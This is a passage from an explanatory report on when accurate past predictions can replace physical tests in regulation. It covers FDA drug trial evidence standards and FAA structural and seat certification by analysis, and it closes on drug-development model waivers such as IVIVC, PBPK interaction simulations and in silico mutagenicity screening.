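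During a large trial, a data monitoring committee of outside experts reviews the results as they accumulate, which the sponsor's trial staff normally cannot see. The committee can recommend stopping the trial if patients are coming to harm or if it is already clear whether the drug works. The sponsor usually appoints and pays the members, but they should have no important financial interest in the outcome.

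### One pivotal trial or two?

To approve a drug, the FDA must find "substantial evidence" that it works. The statute requires adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has its claimed effect. Congress introduced this standard in 1962, and the FDA interpreted it as two trials, according to STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*. In 1997, Congress added that one adequate and well-controlled trial can be enough if there is also confirmatory evidence, for example from trials of the same drug in a closely related disease.

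One reason to require a second trial is that a useless drug can succeed in a single trial by chance. Sponsors usually design a trial so that the chance of this is at most 2.5%. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) calculate that 250 of 10,000 useless drugs would succeed if one trial were required, and 6 if both of two trials had to succeed. Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, and Prasad, then head of its centre for biological products, nevertheless announced that one trial with confirmatory evidence would be the agency's new default. They argued that researchers now understand much better how drugs work, and that two trials may give false assurance if they are poorly designed.

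The protection a single trial gives depends on how many of the drugs tested are useless. Suppose 1,000 drugs reach a final trial, 100 of them work, and a working drug succeeds in a trial 90% of the time. After one trial each, 90 working drugs and about 22 useless ones have succeeded, so one success in five is false. After a second trial, 81 working drugs and probably no more than one useless drug remain. If 500 of the 1,000 drugs worked, a single trial would keep the false share below 3%. Prasad and Makary's case is therefore stronger if sponsors are good at picking working drugs beforehand.

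In its draft guidance of June 2026, the FDA likewise says that a threshold of 2.5% may be too lenient for a single trial of a drug with a low prior chance of working. The draft gives sponsors two main ways to rely on one trial. They can combine a sound trial with strong confirmatory evidence, usually from related trials. Or they can run a highly persuasive trial, with a meaningful endpoint, consistent results and few missing data, and support it with early-phase evidence. The FDA also says that two trials with different designs may be more convincing than two identical ones, because a flaw in the design can produce the same wrong result twice. Similarly, one faulty sensor can give two flight computers the same wrong reading.

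The policy remains unsettled. Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised "substantial Evidence" Draft Guidance* (2026) concludes that the draft treats relying on one trial as routine but does not make it the default. Arnold & Porter's *FDA issues revised draft guidance on demonstrating substantial evidence of effectiveness* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes a shift of the default from two trials to what used to be the exception. Prasad and Makary have both left the agency. BioSpace's *FDA disavows Makary, Prasad's papers as lawmaker blasts 'shoot-from-the-hip' policymaking* reports that Kyle Diamantas, who succeeded Makary as acting commissioner, told a member of Congress that two of their other articles were not FDA policy or guidance. His statements did not cover the one-trial article. *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) reports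 that Diamantas has since resigned, effective 4 December.

Practice had changed well before the announcement. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined all novel drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that, from 2017, drugs were most often approved with one supporting study. Kaplan warns that the decline in supporting studies raises concerns about the strength of the evidence for safety and effectiveness.

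### The FDA's review and inspections

The marketing application contains data on individual patients as well as the sponsor's summaries. FDA statisticians can therefore repeat the main analysis and change its assumptions, for example by counting patients who dropped out as treatment failures. Physicians examine deaths and serious side effects, while chemists and toxicologists review the manufacture and the animal studies. For a new molecule, the FDA usually aims to decide within ten months of an initial 60-day check. The sponsor pays more than $4 million for a full application, and such fees fund much of the FDA's drug review. This weakens the agency's financial independence somewhat, but the sponsor cannot choose its reviewers or get the fee back if the reviewers refuse the drug.

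For difficult decisions, the FDA can consult an advisory committee of outside experts, who hear the sponsor and the FDA's reviewers in public and usually vote. The FDA does not have to follow the vote. BioSpace's *Chaotic adcomms threaten to derail FDA’s bid to renew trust* describes two such meetings in the summer of 2026. FDA reviewers called the main trial of Replimune's melanoma treatment RP1 "not interpretable", but the committee voted 10 to 3 for approval. The committee voted 9 to 3 against Capricor's cell therapy for heart disease in Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and the company's chief executive would not rule out legal action over the statistical analysis of the Phase 3 trial. In each case, people who had studied the same trial disagreed about what it showed, so measurements alone would not have resolved the disagreement.

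FDA inspectors visit some of the clinics that ran the trials and compare the submitted data with the original patient records. They may also inspect the factory before approval to check that it can make the drug as the application describes, or the FDA may rely on a recent inspection. Changing a solvent can introduce a harmful impurity even though the intended molecule is the same.

If the FDA decides not to approve the application, it sends the sponsor a complete response letter that lists the deficiencies. Elizabeth Jungman, a former FDA chief of staff, said in June 2026 that companies' press releases can bear "a not-exact relationship" to these letters (BioSpace, *FDA’s radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty*, 2026). The FDA began publishing the letters in 2025 but appears to have paused (Liu, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete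 response letter disclosures*, 2026). Without the letters, anyone who compiles a prediction record from public sources has to rely more on companies' own accounts of their failures.

### Two assessment teams in Europe

In the European Union, sponsors of most new kinds of medicine apply to the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Its scientific committee, whose members mostly come from national regulators, appoints two members as rapporteur and co-rapporteur. They lead separate teams of assessors, normally based in different countries. In the traditional procedure, each team writes its own assessment before the committee debates the drug, although the co-rapporteur's team may sometimes critique the other team's assessment instead. The committee then gives an opinion, by vote if necessary, and the European Commission makes the legal decision.

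The EMA has traditionally worked from the analyses that companies submit, though it began a pilot with patient-level data in 2022. A second review team can notice a weak argument that the first accepted, but both could miss a mistake the company made in processing the data. An FDA statistician who starts from the patient-level data has a better chance of finding it.

### Safety monitoring after approval

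Trials are too small to reveal every rare harm. When a drug is for long-term use in a condition that is not life-threatening, international guidelines say about 1,500 people should have taken it before approval. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 10,000, the chance of seeing even one case among 1,500 people is about 14%.

Sponsors must report serious and unexpected reactions to the FDA within 15 days of learning of them. Doctors and patients can report directly, and FDA analysts search insurance and hospital records for patterns. The agency can require new warnings or further studies, and it can withdraw its approval.

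### How often predictions of benefit fail

The industry association BIO, with Informa and QLS Advisors, published success rates in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021). The rates are based on more than 12,000 decisions to advance a drug or stop its development for a particular disease.

| Step | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Phase 1 to Phase 2 | 52.0% |
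| Phase 2 to Phase 3 | 28.9% |
| Phase 3 to marketing application | 57.8% |
| Application to approval | 90.6% |
| Phase 1 to approval | 7.9% |

The lowest rate is in Phase 2, usually the first serious test of whether the drug helps patients. Companies stop some projects for commercial reasons, so a stopped project doesn't always mean that a prediction was wrong. But among the surveyed Phase 2 and Phase 3 failures with a stated reason, Harrison (2016, *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*) attributed 52% to lack of effectiveness and 24% to safety.

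About four in ten projects that entered Phase 3 did not reach an application, even though sponsors have good reason to predict well and already have results from patients by that stage. Prasad and Makary cite estimates of $30 million to $150 million for the cost of a single pivotal trial, and a company is unlikely to spend that on a drug it expects to fail.

A drug can have its predicted biological effect and still harm patients, as Pfizer's torcetrapib showed. Its developers intended it to prevent heart disease by raising HDL, the "good" cholesterol. In a trial of about 15,000 people, it raised HDL by 72% and lowered LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, by 25%. But the monitoring board found more deaths among patients taking the drug, and Pfizer stopped the trial in December 2006. The final count was 93 deaths with torcetrapib and 59 without it. A prediction record that compared only predicted and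 measured cholesterol would have looked excellent despite the additional deaths.

### What an approval covers

An FDA approval covers a particular drug, made in a particular way, for the uses on its label. The application has sections on chemistry and manufacture, animal studies, the drug's behaviour in the body, clinical results and statistics, but none on how the inventors came up with the molecule. The kidney drug would need the same kinds of evidence if a chemist had designed it by hand. After approval, the sponsor must get the FDA's consent before selling a drug made with a major change to the manufacturing process, but a new version of the generator doesn't require consent because it doesn't change the approved drug.

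The FDA takes the same approach to AI. Its draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), covers AI models that produce information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but expressly excludes drug discovery. The exclusion applies to the AI that designs a molecule, and the molecule still has to go through every stage of review. The guidance had not been finalized by July 2026, when Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that turnover among the agency's leaders had made the pace of its AI plans uncertain.

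### How drug review differs from aircraft review

Regulators judge drugs mostly by experiments on the product itself and aircraft mostly by analysis supported by tests, largely because the two fields differ in what people can calculate and measure. Catastrophic aircraft failures are too rare for engineers to measure their rates, so they have to calculate them. Biologists cannot reliably calculate whether a drug will delay dialysis, but they can measure it in a trial with a few thousand patients.

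The FAA lets manufacturers' employees make many findings on its behalf, while FDA staff review the main evidence for a new drug and decide on approval themselves. The FDA also accepts known harm if the benefit is large enough, as with cancer drugs that make many patients ill, whereas an aircraft manufacturer cannot justify a dangerous trim system on the grounds that the aircraft is otherwise useful.

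In aviation, a good prediction record could therefore strengthen a kind of evidence that authorities already use, the calculations that engineers routinely submit. For a new drug, however, it would have to replace the experiment that shows whether patients benefit, so the sponsor would need a record of correct predictions about patients' health, not only about protein in their urine.

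## When may accurate past predictions replace a test in aviation?

American regulators have let calculations replace some strength tests since the early 1940s, provided that the method has already worked on the same kind of structure. Section 25.307 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Proof of structure*, sets this condition for airliners. The manufacturer must show that the structure is strong enough under every critical load. It may use analysis instead of testing only if the structure "conforms to that for which experience has shown this method to ...". Otherwise, it must test the structure to loads high enough to verify its behaviour up to the required strength. The section for large helicopters, also titled *Proof of structure*, has nearly the same wording.

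A record of past predictions can provide this experience. But the rule ties the experience to a kind of structure, so the manufacturer has to show both that the method's predictions were accurate and that the new structure resembles the ones they covered.

An aircraft structure must meet two strength requirements. It must carry the limit load, which is the highest load expected in service, without harmful permanent deformation. It must also carry the ultimate load, normally 1.5 times the limit load, without failing. The 20 kN in the seat bracket example is an ultimate load.

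### Three classes of structure

The FAA's *Proof of Structure* (2014), an advisory circular, describes one acceptable way to apply the rule. Testing alone is impractical in most cases, so most of the evidence for an airliner's strength is analysis. The FAA treats standard engineering formulas as reliable for structures with a well-defined load path, if the engineers understand the formulas' limits. It expects engineers to validate finite element models of complex structures with full-scale tests.

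The applicant starts by placing the structure in one of three classes, which largely determine the testing.

| Class | Comparison with structures already tested | Testing normally needed |
|---|---|---|
| New | Significantly different design concept or material, or behaviour that the tested analysis does not predict adequately | New strength tests to limit and ultimate load, in support of the analysis |
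| Similar new | Similar or comparable design concept and material | Some additional tests, depending on how much has changed |
| Derivative or similar | Nearly identical design concept, material and stress levels | Possibly none |

An applicant who wants either of the two lighter classes has to show that the method is accurate or tends to err on the safe side. The applicant also has to compare the new structure with the tested one, covering external loads, internal stresses, geometry, load paths, material, and how far the structure bends. The comparison has to include the highest levels reached in the earlier tests and how far the new stresses exceed them. The FAA sets no percentage at which one class becomes another.

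Besides the class, the FAA considers what would happen to the aircraft if the structure failed, and whether heavy items in the cabin could break loose and injure people. It may also consider relevant service experience.

An applicant can rely on tests alone, and must do so if no reliable analysis exists. Because a single specimen may be stronger than average, the applicant must raise the test loads for metal structures that carry flight loads along a single path. The increase is 15% unless the applicant can justify another figure.

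### When the test and the analysis disagree

Most of these tests exist to validate the analysis, so if the measurements don't match the predictions, the FAA expects the applicant to find out why, even if the specimen didn't break below ultimate load. The investigation covers the specimen, the loads used in the test and in the calculation, and the analysis itself. It may lead to a better model, a redesigned part or more tests.

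Bracket C from the earlier table would need such an investigation because it broke at 19.5 kN, below its predicted failure load of 21.0 kN. If the specimen turned out to be thinner than the drawing, the manufacturer could correct the model, confirm that it now gives about 19.5 kN, and argue that a correctly made bracket would hold. If nobody could explain the difference, the manufacturer would need further tests. Under the FAA's approach, the amount of extra testing depends on how well the engineers understand the failure, so an average error of 4.5% across three brackets would not be enough to decide it.

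### A thickened bracket and a branching bracket

Suppose bracket A is a flat plate, 5 mm thick, with a single arm. The analysis predicted that it would break at 24.0 kN, and it broke at 25.0 kN in the test. The airline then orders a heavier seat, which raises the required load from 20 to 24 kN. The generator keeps the outline and the metal but increases the thickness to 6 mm, and the engineers confirm that the existing bolts are strong enough.

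In a flat plate loaded in its own plane, stress is proportional to load divided by thickness. At the new requirement, the thicker bracket carries 24 / 6 = 4 kN per millimetre. Bracket A reached 25 / 5 = 5 kN per millimetre before it broke. The new design therefore stays within the stresses that the test covered, and the load follows the same path. This is close to the FAA's example of a derivative structure, in which a heavier aircraft has higher loads and correspondingly thicker parts, but mostly the same materials and geometry. The manufacturer could reasonably ask to rely on the analysis and the old test.

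Now suppose that the generator returns an unfamiliar shape, with three curved branches that run from the seat to three separate bolts. It must still carry 24 kN. If the branches are equally stiff, as modeled, each carries 8 kN. But if the middle branch is only half as stiff as the others, it carries 4.8 kN and the outer two carry 9.6 kN each, 20% more than predicted. This error cannot occur with bracket A, because its single arm carries the whole load however stiff it is.

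If the manufacturer's analysis has predicted the strength of 500 flat brackets to within 3%, that is good evidence that the analysis works for flat brackets. But none of the 500 tests measured how a load divides between branches, or whether a crack starts where branches meet. The branching bracket would normally be new structure under the FAA's definition, because its geometry and load paths differ significantly from anything the manufacturer has tested. The manufacturer would have to load a specimen to limit and ultimate load and compare the strains in each branch with the predictions.

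The same generator designed both brackets, but that does not affect which class each belongs to. The "method" in section 25.307 is the analysis that predicts strength, and the comparison is between structures. The branching bracket would need the same tests if an engineer had drawn it by hand.

Once the branching bracket has passed its test, the manufacturer can compare later designs to it, and a slightly thicker version might count as derivative. The record extends only to designs similar to tested ones, so it saves little testing if the generator produces a different type of shape every time. The manufacturer could instruct the generator to stay close to tested shapes, but it would lose some of the freedom that made the generator attractive.

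### Antenna fairings and certification by analysis

Certification by analysis means using calculation or simulation in place of some of the physical tests that certification otherwise requires. Much of the current interest is in replacing flight tests, which are expensive and sometimes dangerous. In 2021, the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), a professional society, published a recommended practice for using flight modelling to reduce them. According to *Challenge Problem Overview for the Certification by Analysis Uncertainty Quantification Discussion Group*, by Bekemeyer, Geisbauer and colleagues, the practice's central condition is that the manufacturer must show, with the same confidence as if it had relied on flight tests alone, that its results are adequate for the particular requirement despite possible errors in the model.

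Antenna installations are an established use of simulation in certification. An airline that wants satellite internet adds an antenna on top of the fuselage, under a streamlined cover called a radome. The cover disturbs the air behind it and could make the aircraft shake more than the rule on vibration and buffeting allows. The FAA and EASA accept computational fluid dynamics, the simulation of air flow, as evidence that the cover does not affect the original finding of compliance. EASA has said that such an analysis needs a full Navier–Stokes code, which solves the equations for viscous flow, with robust turbulence modelling. According to Bekemeyer and colleagues, companies have certified large antenna installations by analysis since the early 2000s, including on the Airbus A330-200 and Boeing 737-8.

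In these cases, the aircraft has already passed its flight tests without the cover, so the simulation only has to show that it would still pass with a limited addition. The argument resembles the one for the thickened bracket. It does not extend to every requirement for the cover, because bird strike is usually the load that determines how strong the cover must be.

EASA's *CS 25.301 Loads* lists local loads that engineers typically cannot predict reliably, including those on flaps and slats, control-surface hinges, and any unusual device. The manufacturer may have to measure these loads in flight even if it has already validated its load predictions on a similar aeroplane.

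### Predictive capability beyond the tested conditions

Manufacturers would like simulation to cover conditions that no test has reached. Bekemeyer and colleagues call this predictive capability, a term they take from the engineering literature on verification and validation. It means using a computational model to predict the state of a physical system, including the relevant uncertainties, under conditions for which nobody has validated the model. To claim predictive capability, an engineer must estimate how wrong the model could be outside its validity domain, which is the set of designs and conditions for which its predictions have been compared with measurements.

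In July 2025, the same group, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), Boeing, Airbus and NASA, published a challenge problem to find out how well engineers can do this. Participants start with the Common Research Model, a NASA airliner shape with plenty of published wind-tunnel data, and add a radome about three metres long. They calculate the air pressure on it at conditions from cruise to the maximum dive speed, and the forces at the nine points where it attaches to the fuselage. For each attachment, they report a reserve factor (the strength divided by the load), which must be at least 1, and its uncertainty.

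A reserve factor of 1.2 is comfortable if the true value could be 5% lower, since the factor would still be 1.14. If the true value could be 25% lower, the factor might be 0.9, in which case the attachment would fail the requirement.

The organisers list 21 sources of uncertainty and ask participants to include ten. One arises when engineers measure a model's error on one flow, such as air over a simple bump, and use it to estimate the error on another, such as air over a bump on an aircraft. Applying a record of flat brackets to a branching one raises the same difficulty, but here the participants must quantify the uncertainty. The list omits unforeseen effects and rare events such as bird strikes. Manufacturers typically cover these with safety factors, and the organisers accept that real certification might need physical tests for them.

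Results are due at a conference in January 2027. The organisers themselves identify several gaps that a good set of results would not close:

- *The standard to meet.* The participants will report how confident they are that the radome complies, but nobody has agreed how much confidence is enough. The organisers left that out because it needs further discussion with the authorities.
- *The data.* Companies usually design their tests to check the final aircraft, and only secondarily the models. It is an open question how far test data from one aircraft can validate a model of the next.
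- *The methods.* There are few examples in which engineers have carried uncertainties through several detailed simulations at industrial scale.

The data problem may be the hardest, because certification by analysis is meant to reduce testing, but estimating a model's error properly can require repeated tests. Comparing a new method with current practice is also difficult. Bekemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that existing certification contains many unquantified uncertainties, but decades of evidence show that it produces safe aircraft. A new method has to offer equivalent safety without that history.

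### How closely a seat simulation must match its test

The most detailed numerical criteria are for passenger seats. A new type of seat has to protect a crash-test dummy when engineers violently stop the sled carrying them. The FAA's *Use of Dynamic Analysis Methods for Seat Certification* (2012) quotes the rule as also allowing "rational analysis based on dynamic tests of a similar type seat". When the FAA proposed such tests for small aeroplanes in 1986, it said there was not enough data for numerical analysis to replace them. In 2003 it first issued guidance on how analysis could replace the tests. The current version is *Methodology for Dynamic Seat Certification by Analysis* (2018), which it amended in November 2024.

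The manufacturer first tests a baseline seat and simulates the same test with a computer model. If the results agree closely enough, the manufacturer may use the model for modified versions of that seat. These are the default criteria, but the manufacturer and the FAA can agree on others before the programme starts.

| Quantity | Required match between simulation and test |
|---|---|
| Peak critical loads on the floor, seat belts and spine | Within 10% |
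| Deformation of critical seat parts | Within 10% |
| Head injury score (legal limit 1,000) | Within 100 points |
| Start and end of the head impact used for the score | Within 5 milliseconds |
| Shape of the critical load curves over time | Error of 10% or less |

The last criterion is necessary because two curves can have the same peak for different reasons. The FAA suggests a formula that compares the whole test curve *m* with the whole simulated curve *c*. If I_mm, I_cc and I_mc are the averages over time of *m*², *c*² and *m* × *c*, then

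size error M = √(I_cc / I_mm) − 1

timing error P = (1/π) × arccos(I_mc / √(I_mm × I_cc))

total error = √(M² + P²).

A simulated curve that has the right shape but is 10% too high throughout has a curve error of 10%. A simulated pulse with the right height and shape has a curve error of 50% if it occurs entirely before or after the real one. A record that lists only peak loads can therefore make a poor prediction look excellent. In one of the FAA's examples, the peaks differ by only 0.3%, but the curve error is 60.4% and the simulation plainly does not represent the same physical event.

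The guidance also uses past errors to set a safety margin. Repeated tests of the same seat can give head injury scores that vary by about 200 points either way. Treating this as normal variation, the FAA calculates that a result should be no higher than 890 to give 95% confidence that the true score is below 1,000. In its worked example, a dummy hitting a padded wall scores 700 in the test and 650 in the simulation. The match is close enough, but because the simulated score was 50 points too low, the manufacturer may use the simulation only where it predicts a score below 840, 50 points under the 890 limit.

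The model's permitted use is limited in other ways. A test of a four-legged seat cannot validate a model of a three-legged one, and a forward crash test cannot validate predictions of a vertical impact. The FAA does not accept a comparison with another validated model as validation. It also does not accept a fit obtained by adjusting the model to match the test, because such a fit gives no confidence about untested conditions. If the model has been compared only with seats that did not break, there is little reason to trust it to predict breakage. The manufacturer must also revalidate the model after changing the software version or the computer system. The old comparisons may no longer apply, as with a new generator version.

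This method does not cover the seat bracket, because the FAA excludes changes to the structure that attaches a seat to the floor. Significant changes to that structure's material or the way it transfers load require new dynamic tests. Joints are difficult to model because their parts can slide, separate and share loads in uncertain ways. The old evidence might therefore be enough to show that the thickened bracket meets the static strength rule, but the manufacturer might still have to run a crash test or agree on another method with the FAA.

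### Printed metal and simulation maturity

Many of the shapes that generators propose are easiest to make by metal additive manufacturing (3D printing), which creates the metal's internal structure as it builds the part. Two brackets with the same shape can differ in strength if the laser settings differ, so a record of accurate predictions about shape does not necessarily cover the material.

A steering group with members from NASA, the FAA, industry and universities has studied how simulation could help. According to its report, *Computational Materials for Qualification and Certification (CM4QC) Strategy Document* (Glaessgen, Gorelik and colleagues, 2026), companies mostly use such simulations early in development, partly because engineers and regulators don't trust the results enough to use them in certification. The report also notes that most current software lacks tools for assessing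 uncertainty. It presents its authors' views, not FAA policy.

The group proposes assessing a simulation's maturity under eight headings: the definition of the application and model, the range of applicability, the supporting data, verification, uncertainty, validation, the risk to the part's performance, and documentation. A simulation with excellent validation data might still be immature for a particular bracket if its range of applicability does not include the bracket's alloy or wall thickness, a weakness that a single accuracy score would hide. Millwater, Battaile and colleagues, who include members of the group, describe the assessment as a flexible, non-prescriptive tool that teams can use to document what problems a simulation can handle and how much confidence to place in it. A high maturity level would therefore not oblige an authority to accept the result.

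### Who decides whether the record applies

In each arrangement, the record can replace a test, but somebody outside the design team must accept that it covers the new case. For the thickened bracket, the manufacturer proposes the derivative class, and the FAA or its delegate decides whether the justification is sufficient. For a seat, the FAA approves the certification plan, including how close a match the simulation must achieve. It can accept a model that misses a criterion if the error does not affect the intended use, and it can reject a model whose errors the manufacturer has only rationalised. The FAA distinguishes an explanation, which the manufacturer can support with data, from a rationalisation, which usually cannot withstand scrutiny.

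Deciding whether accurate past predictions can replace a test takes expertise because the main terms, such as "similar" and "nearly identical", have no numerical definition. A reviewer who watches a bracket break in a test needs to know whether the specimen and the load were right. Without the test, the reviewer has to compare the new bracket with the old ones, judge whether it could fail in a way the old ones could not, and check that the old predictions came from the same method. An accurate record can save the manufacturer a specimen and several weeks in the laboratory, but it gives the reviewer more to examine.

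## When may accurate past predictions replace a study in drug development?

Drug regulators waive certain studies if a company's model has already predicted the results of similar ones. They accept such predictions for changes to slow-release tablets, interactions between drugs, and impurities that might damage DNA. None of the waived studies measures whether patients get better. The company must show that the model was accurate and that the new case resembles the old ones, as under the aviation rule on structural analysis.

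### Predicting blood levels from a dissolution test

An extended-release tablet releases its drug over many hours, so a patient can take it less often. If the manufacturer moves production or changes an ingredient, the new tablets might release the drug faster or slower. The usual way to find out is a bioequivalence study, in which volunteers take the old and new tablets at different times and researchers compare the drug levels in their blood. A dissolution test is much cheaper. A technician stirs tablets in liquid and measures how much drug has dissolved at set times.

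An in vitro–in vivo correlation is a model that predicts a drug's blood levels from dissolution test results. The FDA's *Extended Release Oral Dosage Forms* (1997), which the agency still lists as final guidance, explains how a company can build one and use it in place of a bioequivalence study.

Suppose the kidney drug from the earlier example is an extended-release tablet. The company makes slow, medium and fast versions and measures how at least 12 tablets of each dissolve. Volunteers then take all three versions, and researchers measure the drug in their blood. The FDA has accepted data sets with 6 to 36 volunteers. Analysts use the blood levels and the rate at which the body removes the drug to calculate how much the body had absorbed by each hour, which is called deconvolution. If the fraction absorbed has the same relationship to the fraction dissolved for every version, usually a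 linear one, the company has a correlation. It can then use a new dissolution test to predict blood levels over time.

The FDA prefers correlations that predict the whole curve of blood concentration over time. A correlation between one dissolution measurement, such as the share dissolved after four hours, and one blood measurement generally cannot support a waiver.

To check the predictions, the company compares two features of the curve: the peak concentration (Cmax) and the area under the curve (AUC), which measures total exposure to the drug. For each of them,

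prediction error = |measured − predicted| / measured × 100%.

The average error across the versions must be 10% or less for both features, and no single version may exceed 15%. The table applies these limits to two invented correlations for the same tablets. Both predict AUC to within 5%, so whether each one passes depends only on its predictions of the peaks.

| Tablet | Measured peak (ng/ml) | First correlation | Second correlation |
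|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 50 | 54 (error 8%) | 54 (error 8%) |
| Medium | 80 | 76 (5%) | 76 (5%) |
| Fast | 100 | 89 (11%) | 83 (17%) |
| Average error | | 8% | 10% |

The first correlation passes. The second has an acceptable average error, but its 17% error for the fast tablet exceeds the limit for a single version. Without that limit, good predictions for the other two tablets would have hidden the poor one.

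The FDA treats the second result as inconclusive. The company can then test the correlation on a fourth tablet that it didn't use to build the correlation. Suppose this tablet has a measured peak of 90. A prediction of 84 would be 7% off, which would establish the correlation because the error is no more than 10%. A prediction of 76 would be 16% off, and the company would need more data. A prediction of 70 would be 22% off, which the FDA generally considers inadequate. The company can instead limit the correlation to tablets that dissolve at rates between the slow and medium versions, if those two still fit. But a correlation built on two versions supports fewer kinds of waiver unless it has also passed a test on new data.

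For most drugs, a correlation that passes a test on the three tablets analysts used to fit it needs no test on new data, which makes this standard more lenient than the FAA's approach to seat simulations. For drugs with a narrow therapeutic index, where a small change in blood level can be dangerous or make the drug ineffective, the FDA always expects a test on new data.

Now the company moves production to another factory. It dissolves the new tablets, and the first correlation predicts a peak of 70, about 8% below the 76 predicted for the original medium tablet. The FDA will probably waive the human study, because it allows a difference of up to 20% in the predicted peak and AUC for changes of this type. This limit applies to predictions, so the true difference can be larger. If the correlation predicted a peak 19% below the original's but overestimated the new tablets' peak by 10%, the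 true peak would be about 26% below the original's, assuming that the prediction for the original was exact.

With three versions, the company can also seek waivers for changes to the manufacturing process and to the ingredients that control release, as long as the amounts stay within the range it studied. But the FDA does not recommend using a correlation to approve

- a tablet with a different release mechanism,
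- a strength outside the range that clinical trials have shown to be safe and effective,
- another company's tablet, even one with the same release mechanism, or
- a change to another ingredient that may significantly affect how the body absorbs the drug.

In the last case, the dissolution test could look normal while the blood levels changed, because the correlation holds only if the gut absorbs the dissolved drug as before.

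The FDA came to accept these correlations slowly. A workshop it co-sponsored in 1987 concluded that the science could not yet produce meaningful correlations consistently. The agency found 9 correlations in 60 applications for extended-release drugs from 1982 to 1992, and 9 in 12 applications from the year to October 1995. *Applications of In Vitro–In Vivo Correlations in Generic Drug Development* (Kaur, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) described deficiencies that persisted in some companies' correlations 18 years after the guidance set out criteria.

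### Simulating how one drug affects another

Enzymes in the liver and gut, many of them from the CYP family, break down most drugs. If one drug blocks the enzyme that removes another, the second drug builds up in the blood and may become toxic. Companies test for this by giving volunteers a drug alone and then together with the suspected blocker. They cannot test every combination that patients might take, so they also use physiologically based pharmacokinetic (PBPK) models. These models calculate a drug's concentration in blood and tissues over time from how the body absorbs, distributes and removes it.

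A simpler formula shows where the prediction of an interaction comes from. Let *f* be the share of the drug that the enzyme normally removes, *I* the concentration of the blocker, and *K* the concentration that would halve the enzyme's activity. The blocker then multiplies the drug's AUC by

1 / [*f* / (1 + *I*/*K*) + (1 − *f*)].

If the enzyme removes 90% of the drug and the blocker's concentration is nine times *K*, the enzyme works at a tenth of its normal rate, and the AUC rises 5.3-fold. If the enzyme really removes 95% of the drug, the AUC rises 6.9-fold. A small error in one laboratory measurement can therefore cause a large error in the prediction. A PBPK model repeats this kind of calculation as the concentrations of both drugs rise and fall.

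Researchers have compared many such predictions with trials. In a technical response on the Simcyp Simulator, a widely used PBPK program, EMA (2023) lists a simulation in which the antifungal fluconazole raised exposure to omeprazole, a stomach-acid drug, 6.76-fold. The measured increase was 6.29-fold, so the prediction was 7% too high. *Prediction of CYP-mediated DDIs involving inhibition*, a page by the program's vendor, Certara, summarises a larger comparison by Kilford and colleagues. They simulated 123 trials in which the blocker competed with the drug for the enzyme and 78 in which it disabled the enzyme. The average ratio of predicted to measured change in AUC was 0.92 for the first group and 1.03 for the second.

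These averages look excellent, but they show only whether the predictions are too high or too low overall. If a program predicted twice the true value for one drug and half the true value for another, the geometric mean of the ratios would be 1. A regulator also needs to know how far individual predictions miss.

In August 2025, the EMA qualified Simcyp for predicting certain interactions, the first time it had done so for any PBPK program. According to Certara, the decision covers three uses in which simulations can replace clinical interaction studies. EMA's *Qualification Opinion for Simcyp Simulator* limits it to:

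- one version of the program, V19 R1, and the drug models supplied with it for the qualification,
- six enzymes or closely related pairs of enzymes,
- drugs that block these enzymes, by either of the two mechanisms that Kilford and colleagues examined, and
- healthy Caucasian adults.

The EMA added the restriction to adults before finalizing the opinion, because the draft had specified only a "Caucasian healthy subject population". EMA's *Draft Qualification Opinion for Simcyp Simulator* also makes the user responsible for judging whether a particular case lies within these limits. For models of individual drugs, the EMA usually expects the predicted AUC and peak concentration to be within a factor of 1.25 of the measured values. During the consultation, a commenter asked the agency to allow a factor of 2 in some cases. EMA's *Overview of comments received on the draft Qualification Opinion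 for Simcyp Simulator* records that the agency made no change.

The restriction to one version matters because Certara has since developed versions V20 to V24. Certara (2026) simulated the same collection of trials in each of these versions, with 220 comparisons for AUC and 159 for the peak. It proposes testing whether their predictions are equivalent to V19's. In an equivalence test, the analyst sets the largest acceptable difference in advance, then must show that the real difference is smaller. Failing to find a difference is not enough, because a small or noisy comparison could miss one. A similar test might work for a new generator version, if its developers could run it on old problems with measured results.

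Regulators and the drug industry agree on common international guidelines through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Its guideline on drug interactions, M12, took effect in the EU on 30 November 2024, according to EMA's *ICH M12 Guideline on drug interaction studies* (2024). Certara's *PBPK for Drug-Drug Interactions (DDI)* quotes a passage from M12 that allows modelling, in some situations, to translate laboratory results to patients "without a clinical DDI study".

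The FDA had accepted such simulations long before M12. When it approved the blood-cancer drug ibrutinib in 2013, the company had measured the effect of ketoconazole, a strong blocker, which raised ibrutinib's AUC 24-fold. For two moderate blockers, the label gave simulated increases of six- to nine-fold instead of trial results. The company had measured the drug with no blocker and with a strong one, so the simulation had to estimate only the effects in between.

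Some drug interactions remain hard to predict. A review by an industry group, *Future directions in drug-drug interaction evaluations* (2025), lists problems with the laboratory data used for the predictions, including how to account for drugs that bind to proteins and interpret weak effects on enzymes. It also examines drugs whose breakdown products make the body produce more of an enzyme, an effect that the EMA's qualification of Simcyp does not cover.

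### Screening impurities for damage to DNA

Chemical synthesis leaves traces of reagents and by-products in a drug, and a few of these could cause cancer by damaging DNA. The standard laboratory check is the Ames test. Researchers take bacteria that cannot make an essential nutrient, expose them to the chemical, and count how many regain the ability through mutation. If an impurity has no adequate laboratory data, ICH's guideline M7, *Assessment and Control of DNA Reactive (Mutagenic) Impurities in Pharmaceuticals* (last revised in 2023), lets a company use two computer predictions in place of this test.

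Both programs start from the impurity's chemical structure, but they must use complementary methods. One applies expert-written rules to find groups of atoms that often react with DNA, such as aromatic amines. The other uses statistics to learn from past test results which structural features tend to occur in mutagens, the chemicals that cause mutations. If neither program finds a concern, ICH accepts that the impurity is not a mutagenic concern and recommends no further testing.

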